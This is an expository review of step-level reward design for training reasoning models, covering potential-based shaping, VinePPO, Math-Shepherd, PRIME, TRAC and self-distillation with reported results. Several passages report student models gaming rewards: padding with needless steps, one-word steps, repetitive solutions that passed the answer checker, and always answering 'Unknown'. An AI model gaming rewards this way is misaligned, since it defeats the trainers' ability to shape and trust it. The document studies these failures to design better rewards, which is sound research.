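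Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their answer starts with a potential Φ(s), a number attached to each state s, which here is the question and the solution so far. When the student moves from s to s', it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potential the designer chooses, the best policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it. Ng and colleagues proved a converse too. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

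Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate it with a bicycle on a short track. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every forward move earns a bonus of 3, going forward and back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so a cyclist that keeps repeating this loop can earn more than 100. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position forward, moving back subtracts 3 and the loop earns −2 in total.

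With γ = 1, the bonuses along a solution sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The theorem requires Φ to be 0 at the end, and every rollout starts from the same question, so every solution receives the same total bonus, with or without padding.

Raw teacher scores don't satisfy this condition because they reward the quality of each sentence instead of the change in how promising the solution is. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction for walking robots. Defining Φ as the running total of centred scores would make each score the change in Φ, but the theorem also requires Φ to end at 0. This Φ ends at 0.9 for the three sound sentences and at 1.0 for the padded version, and the difference is the gain from padding. Subtracting the total at the end would restore the guarantee, but it would also cancel the gain from good sentences.

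A teacher could instead estimate the chance that the solution so far will succeed and use that as Φ. A needless sentence that leaves the estimate unchanged would earn nothing. A sentence that misleads the teacher into raising its estimate by 0.1 would earn 0.1, then lose it at the end. Rewards for progress from one step to the next have this form, but many omit the deduction at the end, which gives the student a reason to finish on something that only looks promising.

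The guarantee also limits what the student can learn from such a bonus. The bonus lowers the expected return from a state s, and from each action in it, by the same amount, Φ(s), so the true advantages don't change. It helps by making them easier to estimate. If Φ is close to the return the student can expect, the value network has little left to learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for several algorithms the bonus has the same effect as starting from value estimates based on Φ. The bonus can therefore speed up learning toward an existing reward, but it can't replace one. ARES has no separate reward for a correct answer, so if its scores took this form, every rationale would earn the same total and the student would have nothing to learn.

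### Mixing step rewards with answer rewards

Most systems add step rewards to an answer reward, and the relative weights can be misleading when the step rewards are summed. Gao and colleagues gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. Six steps scored 0.95 each add up to 5.7, which is more than the correct answer earns. CAPO, which uses weights of 2 for the answer and 1 for the steps, avoids this because it doesn't sum step rewards along the solution.

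Normalising the scores does not remove the incentive to pad. In the table above, accuracy in the run with scores normalised as in *DeepSeekMath* held for two epochs and then collapsed. A needless step still raises the total if it scores above average, and simple statements usually do.

If the algorithm normalises step totals and answer rewards separately, it can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose four rollouts have step totals of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If only one of the four answers is correct, its normalised reward is +1.73, so a difference of 0.01 in the step total matters almost as much as being right. Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their main experiments by comparing each rollout's answer reward with the average of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation.

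The student can game answer checks too. In one run with both kinds of reward, Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards. At step 361, the student began writing long, highly repetitive solutions that still ended in the correct answer. The checker accepted them, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Giving repetitive solutions a reward of 0 barely helped, because the student found forms of repetition that the team's detector missed.

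### Where one step ends and the next begins

The reward also depends on how the program splits a solution into steps. Answer B earns a total of 0.6 as four sentences. If the student splits its first sentence in two and each half scores 0.9, the total rises to 1.0, though the mathematics is the same. If the program instead joins the last two sentences and the teacher gives the pair 0.1, the total falls to 0.3, and the sound plan to add the amounts gets the same negative score as the faulty addition.

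When punctuation or line breaks mark the steps, the student can change how many there are. Gao and colleagues' student exploited this by writing one-word steps, while the PURE student with the unsuitable baseline merged everything into one step. The rule for combining scores determines whether splitting or merging raises the reward. Summing the scores rewards splitting good sentences into more steps. Taking the minimum does not, but it can reward merging, because the teacher may rate a whole passage more highly than the weak sentence in it.

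One alternative is to split the text where the reasoning moves from one subproblem to another. Zhang describes segment policy optimization, which does this and gives a passage such as one that sets up an equation its own credit. Splitting by length is cruder but harder to manipulate. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) group the text into chunks of roughly equal token count, extend each to the next line break and cap the number of chunks. The model then gains no reward by adding full stops, though a chunk may contain both a sound argument and a mistake.

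### Charging for needless steps

Li and colleagues' method, SWAP, penalizes needless steps so that the student writes less. It uses no teacher. After each chunk, it measures the probability the student assigns to the correct answer, and rewards the chunk only if this probability exceeds its previous high. Most chunks made little or no progress, and only 4% gained more than 0.5 on the paper's scale.

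The length target is the median length of the correct solutions in the group, so harder problems get more room. A longer solution receives a total penalty of

P = λ × (L − L_target) / L_target,

where L is its length and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. SWAP divides P among the chunks, giving more of it to those that made less progress. Suppose a correct solution runs to 3,000 tokens when the target is 2,000, and λ is 1. P is then 0.5. If the progress made by four chunks is 1.0, 0, 0 and 0.5, a moderate setting of the method's temperature would divide the penalty into about 0.03, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The net rewards are 0.97, −0.20, −0.20 and 0.43. Shortening either idle chunk would now pay, whereas a sum of teacher scores might have rewarded both for being true.

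SWAP normalises the step rewards over the correct solutions in the group and ignores them when the answer is wrong, so a student isn't rewarded for promising steps that lead to a wrong answer. But it adds each chunk's reward to the advantages of all the earlier tokens, so a passage that makes no progress just before a breakthrough shares the credit, much as the third sentence of answer B shares the blame for the addition.

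On five maths benchmarks, SWAP cut the average reasoning length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised its accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. Laser-D, an earlier method that sets a target length for the whole answer, reached 50.8% with 5,726 tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP and Laser-D had nearly the same accuracy (66.8% and 66.7%), but SWAP's solutions were 11% shorter.

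## Step credit from sampled continuations and from the teacher's token probabilities

A teacher's score for a sentence stands in for something that an experiment could measure. Go back to the point just before the sentence, let the student continue many times with that sentence and many times with an alternative, and compare how often each branch succeeds. Zhang defines the credit of a step a as the contrast

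Δ = E[R with step a] − E[R with alternative a′],

where R is the final reward and both branches start from the same restored state. The branches must also share the same method of continuing and the same answer check, because changing either one changes the quantity. If a′ is whatever the student would usually write at that point, and the student finishes both branches, then Δ is the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s).

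Zhang treats AI judges and process reward models as proxies for this contrast until someone has calibrated them against it. Neither ARES nor CAPO reports such a calibration. A judge can correctly label a sentence as true and still give it the wrong credit. A teacher using the ARES prompt would probably make this mistake on the opening multiplication in the pencil problem. Researchers could calibrate a teacher by measuring Δ for a few hundred sentences and checking whether the teacher's scores rise and fall with it.

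### Counting successes after a restart

A language model is easy to restart partway through its reasoning. A program feeds in the question and the text so far, samples K continuations and counts how many reach the right answer. In the pencil problem with K = 8, suppose 6 continuations succeed after the correct multiplication, but only 1 succeeds after the faulty subtraction, because the student corrects the error in that one. The estimated credit of the subtraction is then 1/8 − 6/8 = −0.625, compared with its true advantage of −0.75.

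The standard error of the estimate is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8 + 0.125 × 0.875 / 8) ≈ 0.19,

so the slip stands out by more than three standard errors. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If a harmless sentence leaves the success rate at 50%, the two estimates will still typically differ by about 0.25 through chance alone. A real change of 5 percentage points would need about 800 continuations from each point to stand out by two standard errors.

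Feeding the text back in may not fully restore the earlier state. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), where this kind of restart added noise to token credit. To measure the noise, Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches. The problem is worse for agents, since the text may not record a changed file or web page. Zhang proves that without the hidden state, the text, the action and the reward are sometimes not enough to determine even the sign of a step's credit.

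### Labels made once, before training

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used continuations to label training data for a process reward model. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations from every step of about 440,000 solutions. If the solutions averaged six steps, that would be about 21 million continuations. *Math-Shepherd* acknowledges the heavy computing cost but says that human labels would cost far more. Once trained, the reward model scores each new step without further continuations.

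The method can label a step in two ways. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, so the two points in the pencil example would get 0.75 and 0.125. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so both points would get 1, and the faulty subtraction would count as a good step. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for convenience and found that the two kinds of label worked about equally well for choosing answers.

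Hard labels also become more lenient as K grows. If the student recovers from a mistake in 5% of continuations, the mistake has a 19% chance of being labelled correct with four continuations and a 34% chance with eight. On 160 steps from school word problems that the team labelled by hand, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter model were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. Larger models gave better labels, so the 7-billion-parameter model's labels may have been worse.

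For reinforcement learning, PPO gave the student the reward model's score at the end of each step. The comparison run used an outcome reward model built on the same base model:

| Student and training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, before reinforcement learning | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, outcome reward model | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, step scores | 73.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
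| Mistral-7B, outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistral-7B, step scores | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step scores beat outcome scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The models date from 2023 and had low starting accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across training runs. The reward model also lost its advantage over majority voting as the student improved. On MATH problems, the answers it chose were correct more often than those chosen by majority voting before reinforcement learning (37.3% vs. 35.1%), but less often afterwards (41.1% vs. 42.3%).

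### Continuations during training

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) samples its continuations from the current student, so they can't become outdated in this way. It replaces PPO's value network with nine continuations from each step boundary. A step's credit is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it, and every token in the step receives that credit. The final reward still comes from a program that checks the answer, and no teacher is involved.

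The team tested how well each method predicts success by running 256 continuations from each point and treating the share that succeeded as the true rate. Estimates from PPO's value network were within 0.05 of that rate at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. VinePPO's nine samples are too few for such accuracy when the true rate is near 50%, so most of its close estimates must come from points where the student nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the value network did little better than chance for most of training.

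VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both GSM8K and MATH, with students of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. All the PPO settings stayed the same, so the gain over PPO must come from better credit rather than extra knowledge. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success, so credit estimates from nine continuations contain a lot of noise around zero, but this noise is unbiased and averages out over many rollouts. Of the three values of K tested (1, 3 and 9), the largest gave the best accuracy and the fastest progress per hour of training.

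Each VinePPO training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small student and up to twice as long for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small student and two-thirds for the large one. Those solutions were short by current standards. Sampling K continuations at each of n equal-length steps adds about K(n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as the rollout contains. For nine continuations, that is about 40 times for an eight-step solution and 4,000 times for a 900-sentence chain. Splitting the long chain into 30 segments would reduce this to about 140 times, but each segment would mix good and bad sentences.

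### Progress for a different model

Math-Shepherd's score measures how promising the solution is after a step, which depends partly on the steps before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give an example of two steps from different points in a search. One lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but leaves it high, while the other raises it by 0.20 from a low start. Ranking by the chance of success favours the step that did damage. They reward the change instead, and measure it on a separate model, which they call the *prover*. Each step is worth

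Q(student) + α × A(prover),

where Q is the student's chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance of success across the step, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The student's own true advantages would add nothing as an extra reward, since reinforcement learning on final answers already weights steps by them. VinePPO still improves results because it estimates those advantages more accurately, whereas a prover supplies different information.

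A very strong prover also fails. It can recover from almost any step, so good and bad steps look alike. The effect is easy to calculate for a "best-of-K" prover, which takes K samples from the student and counts as successful if any is correct. If the student succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the change it would measure across a bad step:

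| Effect of the bad step on the student | Student itself | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, success falls from 10% to 2% | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.49 |
| Easier problem, success falls from 50% to 30% | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.00 |

When Setlur and colleagues used these provers to guide a search with a 2-billion-parameter model, best of 4 worked better than best of 2 or best of 32. When they rewarded a student for a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance, the student learned only to rephrase the question.

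The main reinforcement learning runs used a verifier trained on previously sampled continuations to predict the prover's progress. Gemma students of 2 and 9 billion parameters gained more than 7% in accuracy over training with outcome rewards, according to the results section (the abstract says more than 6%), and matched the accuracy of outcome-reward training with about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both students, even though each student overtook it early in training. A useful source of step credit therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the student, which complicates the case for a powerful teacher, at least where a program can check final answers.

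### Rewards from the ratio of two models

Continuations estimate a step's credit by generating more text. A cheaper approach is to compare the probabilities that two models give to text the student has already written. PRIME (2025), short for process reinforcement through implicit rewards, does this with a reward model and a reference model. The reward for token yₜ in an answer to question x is

rₜ = β × [log π_reward(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)],

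where β is a scaling factor. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is β × log 2, or 0.69 with β set to 1. At probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2, it is −1.39.

The token rewards add up to β times the log ratio for the complete answer. Developers can therefore train the reward model on answers labelled right or wrong, so that the total predicts correctness, and then read off each token's reward. The labels constrain only the total, so the reward may be divided badly among the tokens even when the total is correct.

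Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRAC*, compared PRIME with other rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On AIME 2024, PRIME scored 25.8%, GRPO with answer checks 23.7%, and GRPO with an existing 7-billion-parameter process reward model 24.7%. On AIME 2025, the published table lists PRIME at 20.4% and plain GRPO at 27.1%, which would put GRPO above every finer-grained reward in the table. The GRPO figure may be a misprint, because Wu, Tan and colleagues write that their own method was best on both contests. The test was run by a rival team and covered only two contests of 30 questions each.

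### The teacher's probability for every token

In ordinary distillation, the student practises on the teacher's text, which is unlike its own, and at test time its errors can lead it into situations it never saw in training. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for each token. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trace this approach to work by Agarwal and others and to a 2025 blog post by Kevin Lu and the AI company Thinking Machines. The student minimises

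E[ Σₜ ( log π_student(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ) ],

averaged over answers that the student samples. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The *forward* version averages over the teacher's answers.

With the sign reversed, each term becomes a reward for one token. Suppose the student gives "218" a probability of 0.6 in the pencil problem and the teacher gives it 0.02. The reward is log(0.02 / 0.6) = −3.40. For the correct "288", with a student probability of 0.9 and a teacher probability of 0.95, the reward is +0.05. The teacher reads the wrong number as part of the preceding text, so it may well give the later division a high probability and penalize that sentence little.

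ARES needs only the teacher's written reply, which any commercial model can provide, while on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which many services don't supply. Matching probabilities is also simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. Some versions of on-policy distillation compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. For a 23,000-token chain and a 150,000-token vocabulary, this would mean transferring about 3.5 billion numbers instead of 23,000.

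Where the teacher's token probabilities are available, getting them takes little compute, because the teacher processes the rollout only once and doesn't write anything. In the TRAC experiments, this raised the time per training step from 185 to 210 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter student. But the signal measures agreement with the teacher, not how much a reasoning step contributes to a right answer, so a valid argument that the teacher would rarely write gets a low score, as a mistake would.

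### Deciding when to trust the teacher

Wu and colleagues found that even a 32-billion-parameter teacher sometimes gave wrong solutions higher average rewards than correct ones. Their method, TRAC, multiplies each token reward by three weights between 0 and 1:

- The problem weight falls as the teacher becomes less certain while reading the reference solution, a sign that it may not be able to solve the problem.
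- The rollout weight is 1 or 0. A correct rollout keeps its token rewards only if the teacher finds it more probable than the average wrong one, and a wrong rollout only if the teacher finds it less probable than the average correct one.
- The token weight falls as the teacher's uncertainty about the next token rises.

TRAC adds the weighted teacher reward to GRPO's usual advantage. Suppose the weights for the incorrect token "218" are 0.67, 1 and 0.77. Multiplying by them shrinks the teacher's reward from −3.40 to −1.75, and adding the group advantage of −0.58 gives the token −2.33. With the same weights, the correct "288" gets about −0.55. The teacher's reward makes the penalty for the error much larger, but it does not cancel the penalty that correct steps receive when the final answer is wrong.

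The student in the ablation was Qwen3-8B-Base. Its teacher was Qwen3-8B, a further-trained model of the same size, except in the last row:

| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 25.6% | 20.2% |
| With raw teacher rewards | 26.3% | 21.5% |
| With the problem weight | 27.9% | 23.0% |
| With the rollout weight | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| With the token weight | 27.0% | 22.5% |
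| With all three weights | 29.5% | 24.0% |
| With all three weights and a 32B teacher | 29.9% | 24.3% |

Each AIME score covers 240 attempts, eight per question, so on AIME 2024 raw teacher rewards added about two correct attempts and the full method about nine. The average over six maths benchmarks is stronger evidence. It was 50.3% with GRPO and 53.6% with TRAC. Two of the weights rely on known solutions or answers, so part of the improvement comes from better use of the answer key. A teacher four times as large added only 0.4 points on AIME 2024.

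The order of the calculation also affected accuracy, which dropped from 29.5% to 26.8% on AIME 2024 when Wu and colleagues added the teacher's rewards before GRPO's normalisation instead of after it. A rollout could then score below the others in its group because TRAC had switched off the teacher's rewards for it, which penalised the student for the teacher's unreliability.

### Turning a written critique into token credit

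A teacher that returns only text can still provide credit for single tokens, if the student's own probabilities do the conversion. In *self-distillation*, one model plays both roles. As the student it sees only the question, and as the teacher it also sees extra context c, such as a reference solution or feedback on its attempt. The advantage of a token is

Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, c, y₍<t₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎).

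According to Kara and Ersoy, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter and others (2026), showed that this gives an update of the same form as GRPO's, but with a separate advantage for each token. Gensyn, the company where Kara and Ersoy did the study, also published a shorter account, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. Its demonstration uses a program with "=" where Python needs "==". When the context points out the error, the model's probabilities fall sharply around the faulty symbol and change little elsewhere.

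Kara and Ersoy tested which kind of context works best for training a student model, Qwen3-1.7B. In one version, a critic model, QwQ-32B, saw the reference solution and the student's attempt. The critic copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there in the student's style. A second version used the reference solution itself as the context.

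The wording of the context had a large effect on the credit. When the context contained the reference solution, tokens got negative advantages even in a fully correct answer, because the reference phrased the same reasoning differently. The same happened when the critic wrote that the steps were correct without copying them. If the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the model tended to copy the quotation, and the mistake got a positive advantage. When the critic copied only the correct steps, advantages were positive before the error and sharply negative around it, as the researchers wanted. These observations come from plots of individual answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works.

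With 12 attempts at each of 30 test problems, average accuracy was 19.7% for GRPO, 30.6% for self-distillation with the reference solution and 35.8% for self-distillation with the step-by-step critique. The comparison with GRPO is loose because the model reasoned in its extended "thinking" mode as teacher but not as student, so the student may have gained from that mode as well as from the context. Both self-distillation runs share this advantage, so the 5-point difference between them is more informative. Even so, the researchers trained on only 282 problems and reported the best checkpoint for each measure on the test problems themselves, which inflates every method's score. The critique also takes the most compute, because a capable model has to write a new one for every rollout, while a reference solution can be reused across many training runs.

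### The sources compared

| Source of credit | Unit | Access needed | Main cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores or error lists (ARES, CAPO) | Sentence or short paragraph | Teacher's text | One or more teacher replies per rollout | Rewards true but useless steps, or flags sound ones |
| Reward model trained on continuations (Math-Shepherd) | Step | Known answers and a model to continue solutions | Millions of continuations before training | Passes mistakes that later text repairs, and becomes outdated |
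| Continuations during training (VinePPO) | Step | Known answers and the student | Several continuations from every step | Sampling noise |
| Progress for a prover (*Rewarding Progress*) | Step | Known answers and a second model | Continuations before training | Shows no difference between steps if the prover is too weak or too strong |
| Implicit rewards (PRIME) | Token | Labelled answers and two models' probabilities | Training a reward model | May divide a correct total wrongly among tokens |
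| Teacher's probabilities (on-policy distillation, TRAC) | Token | Teacher's probability for each token | One teacher pass over each rollout | Penalises valid text that the teacher would rarely write |
| Critique with self-distillation | Token | Critic's text and the student's own probabilities | A full written critique per rollout | Penalises differences in wording |

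## Whether per-step rewards improve reasoning

To test per-step rewards fairly, researchers would train two copies of the same student model on the same questions with the same computing power. A single teacher model would score every step that either copy writes, with the same access to the answer key. One copy would receive each score as a reward for that step, while the other would receive the average of its scores as a single reward for the whole answer. If the first copy reasons better after training, the per-step rewards must be the cause, because everything else is equal.

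Few studies come close to this. Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment does, as does Qiu and colleagues' comparison of separate sentence rewards with a combined score from the same reward model, but neither studied long reasoning. ARES had no such control, and CAPO's outcome judge gave its student less information than its step judge did.

An equal budget is hard to define when comparing step labels with verdict labels. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the example of a compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. Labelling its reasoning takes 12 judgements, while labelling its verdict takes one. With the same number of examples, a model trained on step labels gets 12 times as many labels as one trained on verdict labels. With the same number of labels, it gets only a twelfth as many examples. The extra labels are expensive when people do the labelling, but matter less when a teacher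 model scores all the steps in one reply.

Studies also measure different kinds of improvement. A student may give more correct answers, make fewer reasoning mistakes, or reach the same accuracy with less training. These improvements don't always occur together. For example, the minimum rule in *Stop Summation* matched the answer check on MATH-500 with less training, so it improved training speed but not accuracy. Reasoning mistakes are the hardest to measure, because a person or a judge model has to read the steps.

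Many of the results in favour of step rewards come from *best-of-N selection*, which doesn't train the student. The student writes N answers, and a program keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model can work well for this and still be unsuitable for training. Suppose it overrates an odd kind of answer that the student writes once in 10,000 attempts. With eight samples per question, such an answer appears for fewer than one question in a thousand. But reinforcement learning makes this kind of answer more likely each time it earns a high reward, so the student can end up writing it regularly.

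### Human step labels in 2022 and 2023

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by a DeepMind team in November 2022, was the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step.

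One solution in the paper shows why the second measure is useful. The student has to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The student correctly gets six masks a day, then claims that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies by 2 to get the right answer, 12. This solution would get full marks if only the final answer were checked.

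| Training | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers only | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then an outcome reward model (ORM) | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then a process reward model (PRM) | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The students in the first two rows were about equally accurate, but the one trained only on correct answers made far more mistakes in its reasoning. The two reward models gave almost identical results. They differed in trace error by less than one solution out of the 200 that annotators read for each model, and in final-answer error by about three questions out of 1,319.

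Much of the improvement in the last two rows came from selection. Each reward model also helped choose the final answer from 96 samples, whereas the first two students used a majority vote. With the ORM choosing its answers, the imitation-trained student had a trace error of 4.4% and a final-answer error of 14.8% before any reinforcement learning. When the students gave a single answer without selection, the final-answer error was slightly lower after training with the ORM's coarser labels (31.2%) than after training with the PRM (34.4%).

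Information about steps may still have helped, because the ORM had become something close to a PRM. After every step, it predicted whether the final answer would be right. These predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The DeepMind team suggests that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally. The team warns that the effect may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. The TIPS method later used this effect to train judges.

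The two reward models also learned from very different amounts of data. The ORM learned from 96 solutions for each of about 7,100 problems, or some 680,000 in total. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters and learned from only 1,560 more solutions, with 9,856 step labels. The result shows that a small number of human step labels added little to a well-trained ORM, but not that step rewards don't help in general.

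Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) revisited the question with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. People marked each step of GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the labels more informative, the team mostly chose solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

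The best process reward model (PRM) picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems, well ahead of an outcome reward model (ORM) and majority voting. On newer exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and contest mathematics, with 100 samples per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. But these scores don't isolate the effect of labelling steps, because the ORM was trained on a different set of solutions, which was about ten times as large and hadn't been selected for convincing mistakes as the PRM's had.

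A smaller experiment in the same paper does. The large PRM acted as the teacher and labelled solutions for reward models built on much weaker base models, which had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. All the reward models learned from the same solutions, and only the labels differed:

- The teacher marked the steps up to the first mistake.
- The teacher judged only whether the whole solution was correct.
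- A program checked only the final answer.

The teacher's step labels contain more information than its labels for whole solutions only when a solution is faulty, because they also locate the first mistake. Reward models trained on step labels chose better answers at every dataset size, from one to 200 solutions per problem. Since the teacher and the solutions were the same for both kinds of label, this is good evidence that training on the location of mistakes improves a reward model.

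Lightman and colleagues also measured the effect of the teacher's knowledge separately. Reward models trained on the teacher's verdicts on whole solutions were better than those trained on a check of the final answer. They attribute this to the teacher's ability to reject solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. So both the location of the mistake and the teacher's better judgement helped. However, they deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the result applies only to choosing among finished answers.

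Researchers soon ran the missing training experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters. In 2023, Math-Shepherd reported better results from scoring each reasoning step than from scoring only the outcome. VinePPO, published in 2024, outperformed ordinary PPO by assigning credit to individual steps.

### Two reports of failure in 2025

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known reasoning models, without step rewards. Its January 2025 paper on the model lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because labels from models were not good enough and labels from people don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training. The team still considered PRMs useful for reranking answers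 and for guided search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

The paper doesn't report how much accuracy the PRMs gained or lost. Still, few academic groups can test training at that scale, and the three problems are real. Researchers have since made some progress on each.

Splitting text by length, as SWAP does, avoids having to define a step, and labeling now takes much less work. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a PRM that writes out its checks, using as few as 8,000 step labels, a hundredth of the number in PRM800K. This PRM substantially outperformed both models that were only prompted to judge and conventional PRMs trained on far more labels. But the paper is about checking finished solutions, so it doesn't answer DeepSeek's doubts about training. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses neither human labels nor known answers. A model checks each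 step several times independently, and the method combines the verdicts into labels for training a PRM, which then supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

Reward hacking is the most difficult problem to remove. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) agrees with DeepSeek, arguing that a PRM makes the reward gameable again after answer checks had fixed this. It instead has a program check each step against the declared type of the operation the step uses. This check is exact, but only for solutions built from typed operations. It might confirm, for instance, that a step returns a whole number of pencils, but not that the student needed that number.

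*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) is the other negative report. It introduces two tasks in which a student model must follow a long chain of deductions. In one, the model works out the price of a restaurant dish from statements such as "2 beef burritos cost 12 dollars less than 2 crab cakes". The chains have between 5 and 14 links, and in half the problems one link is missing, so the correct answer is "Unknown". The other task uses chains of logical implications.

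On the price task, GRPO with a reward for correct answers taught all three students to answer "Unknown" every time, which scores exactly 50%. Liu and colleagues then tried many kinds of step reward, splitting the reasoning at sentence ends, at line breaks or at explicit tags. They scored the steps with a judge model, with a program that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, and with measures of the student's uncertainty. None of these rewards gave a useful learning signal on either task for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Their explanation is that good step rewards are very hard to design and that any plausible one worked for only one kind of task.

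A short appendix describes these attempts without settings or results, so nobody can tell whether a different weighting or a better judge would have worked. But the program compared numbers exactly and still failed, so mistakes by the judge can't be the only cause of the failures.

The students' poor starting point may have been part of the problem. Before training, none of them solved more than 0.7% of the answerable price problems, so they had few good later steps to reinforce. Adding a complete correct solution to each group of rollouts, as if the student had written it, did help, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter student from 50% to 99.3%. The *InT* experiments also fit this explanation, since students there made progress after seeing the missing step but not after only having the wrong one removed. But a poor start can't explain everything, because the same student reached 78.3% on the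 logic task with ordinary GRPO, and step rewards still didn't help.

### Partial credit for a small student

*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, from July 2026, reports a large gain from using step information in the reward. Researchers at New York University trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. The outcome reward was the usual check of the final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

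In the pencil problem, the reference calculations would give 288, 228 and 38. The student wrote 288, 218 and a little over 36. One of the three matches, so the process reward is about 0.33, while the outcome reward is 0. Process rewards can therefore favour the attempt with the most matching calculations even when all five rollouts for a question fail.

But the process reward is a single number for the whole solution, so GRPO still gives every step the same advantage. The experiment therefore tests whether information about steps makes a better reward, not whether rewarding steps separately helps.

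| Reward | Correct answers | Share of valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | | |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | | |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 |

The process-only student's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than the outcome-only student's. Part of this advantage may come from the reference solutions, because the process reward used their intermediate results while the outcome reward used only their last number. A student that takes a valid but different route loses process reward, so the method partly teaches it to copy the reference.

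In the paper's table, the student trained only on process rewards has the lowest share of valid reasoning and the longest detours, which contradicts the abstract's claim that this training gives more valid steps and a length closer to the reference. That share, 0.22, is about 10 valid solutions in a sample of 45 questions, compared with 18 for the outcome-only student and 27 for the 90% mixture. Process rewards made this student more accurate but apparently made its reasoning less coherent, and a small outcome reward seems to have prevented most of that decline.

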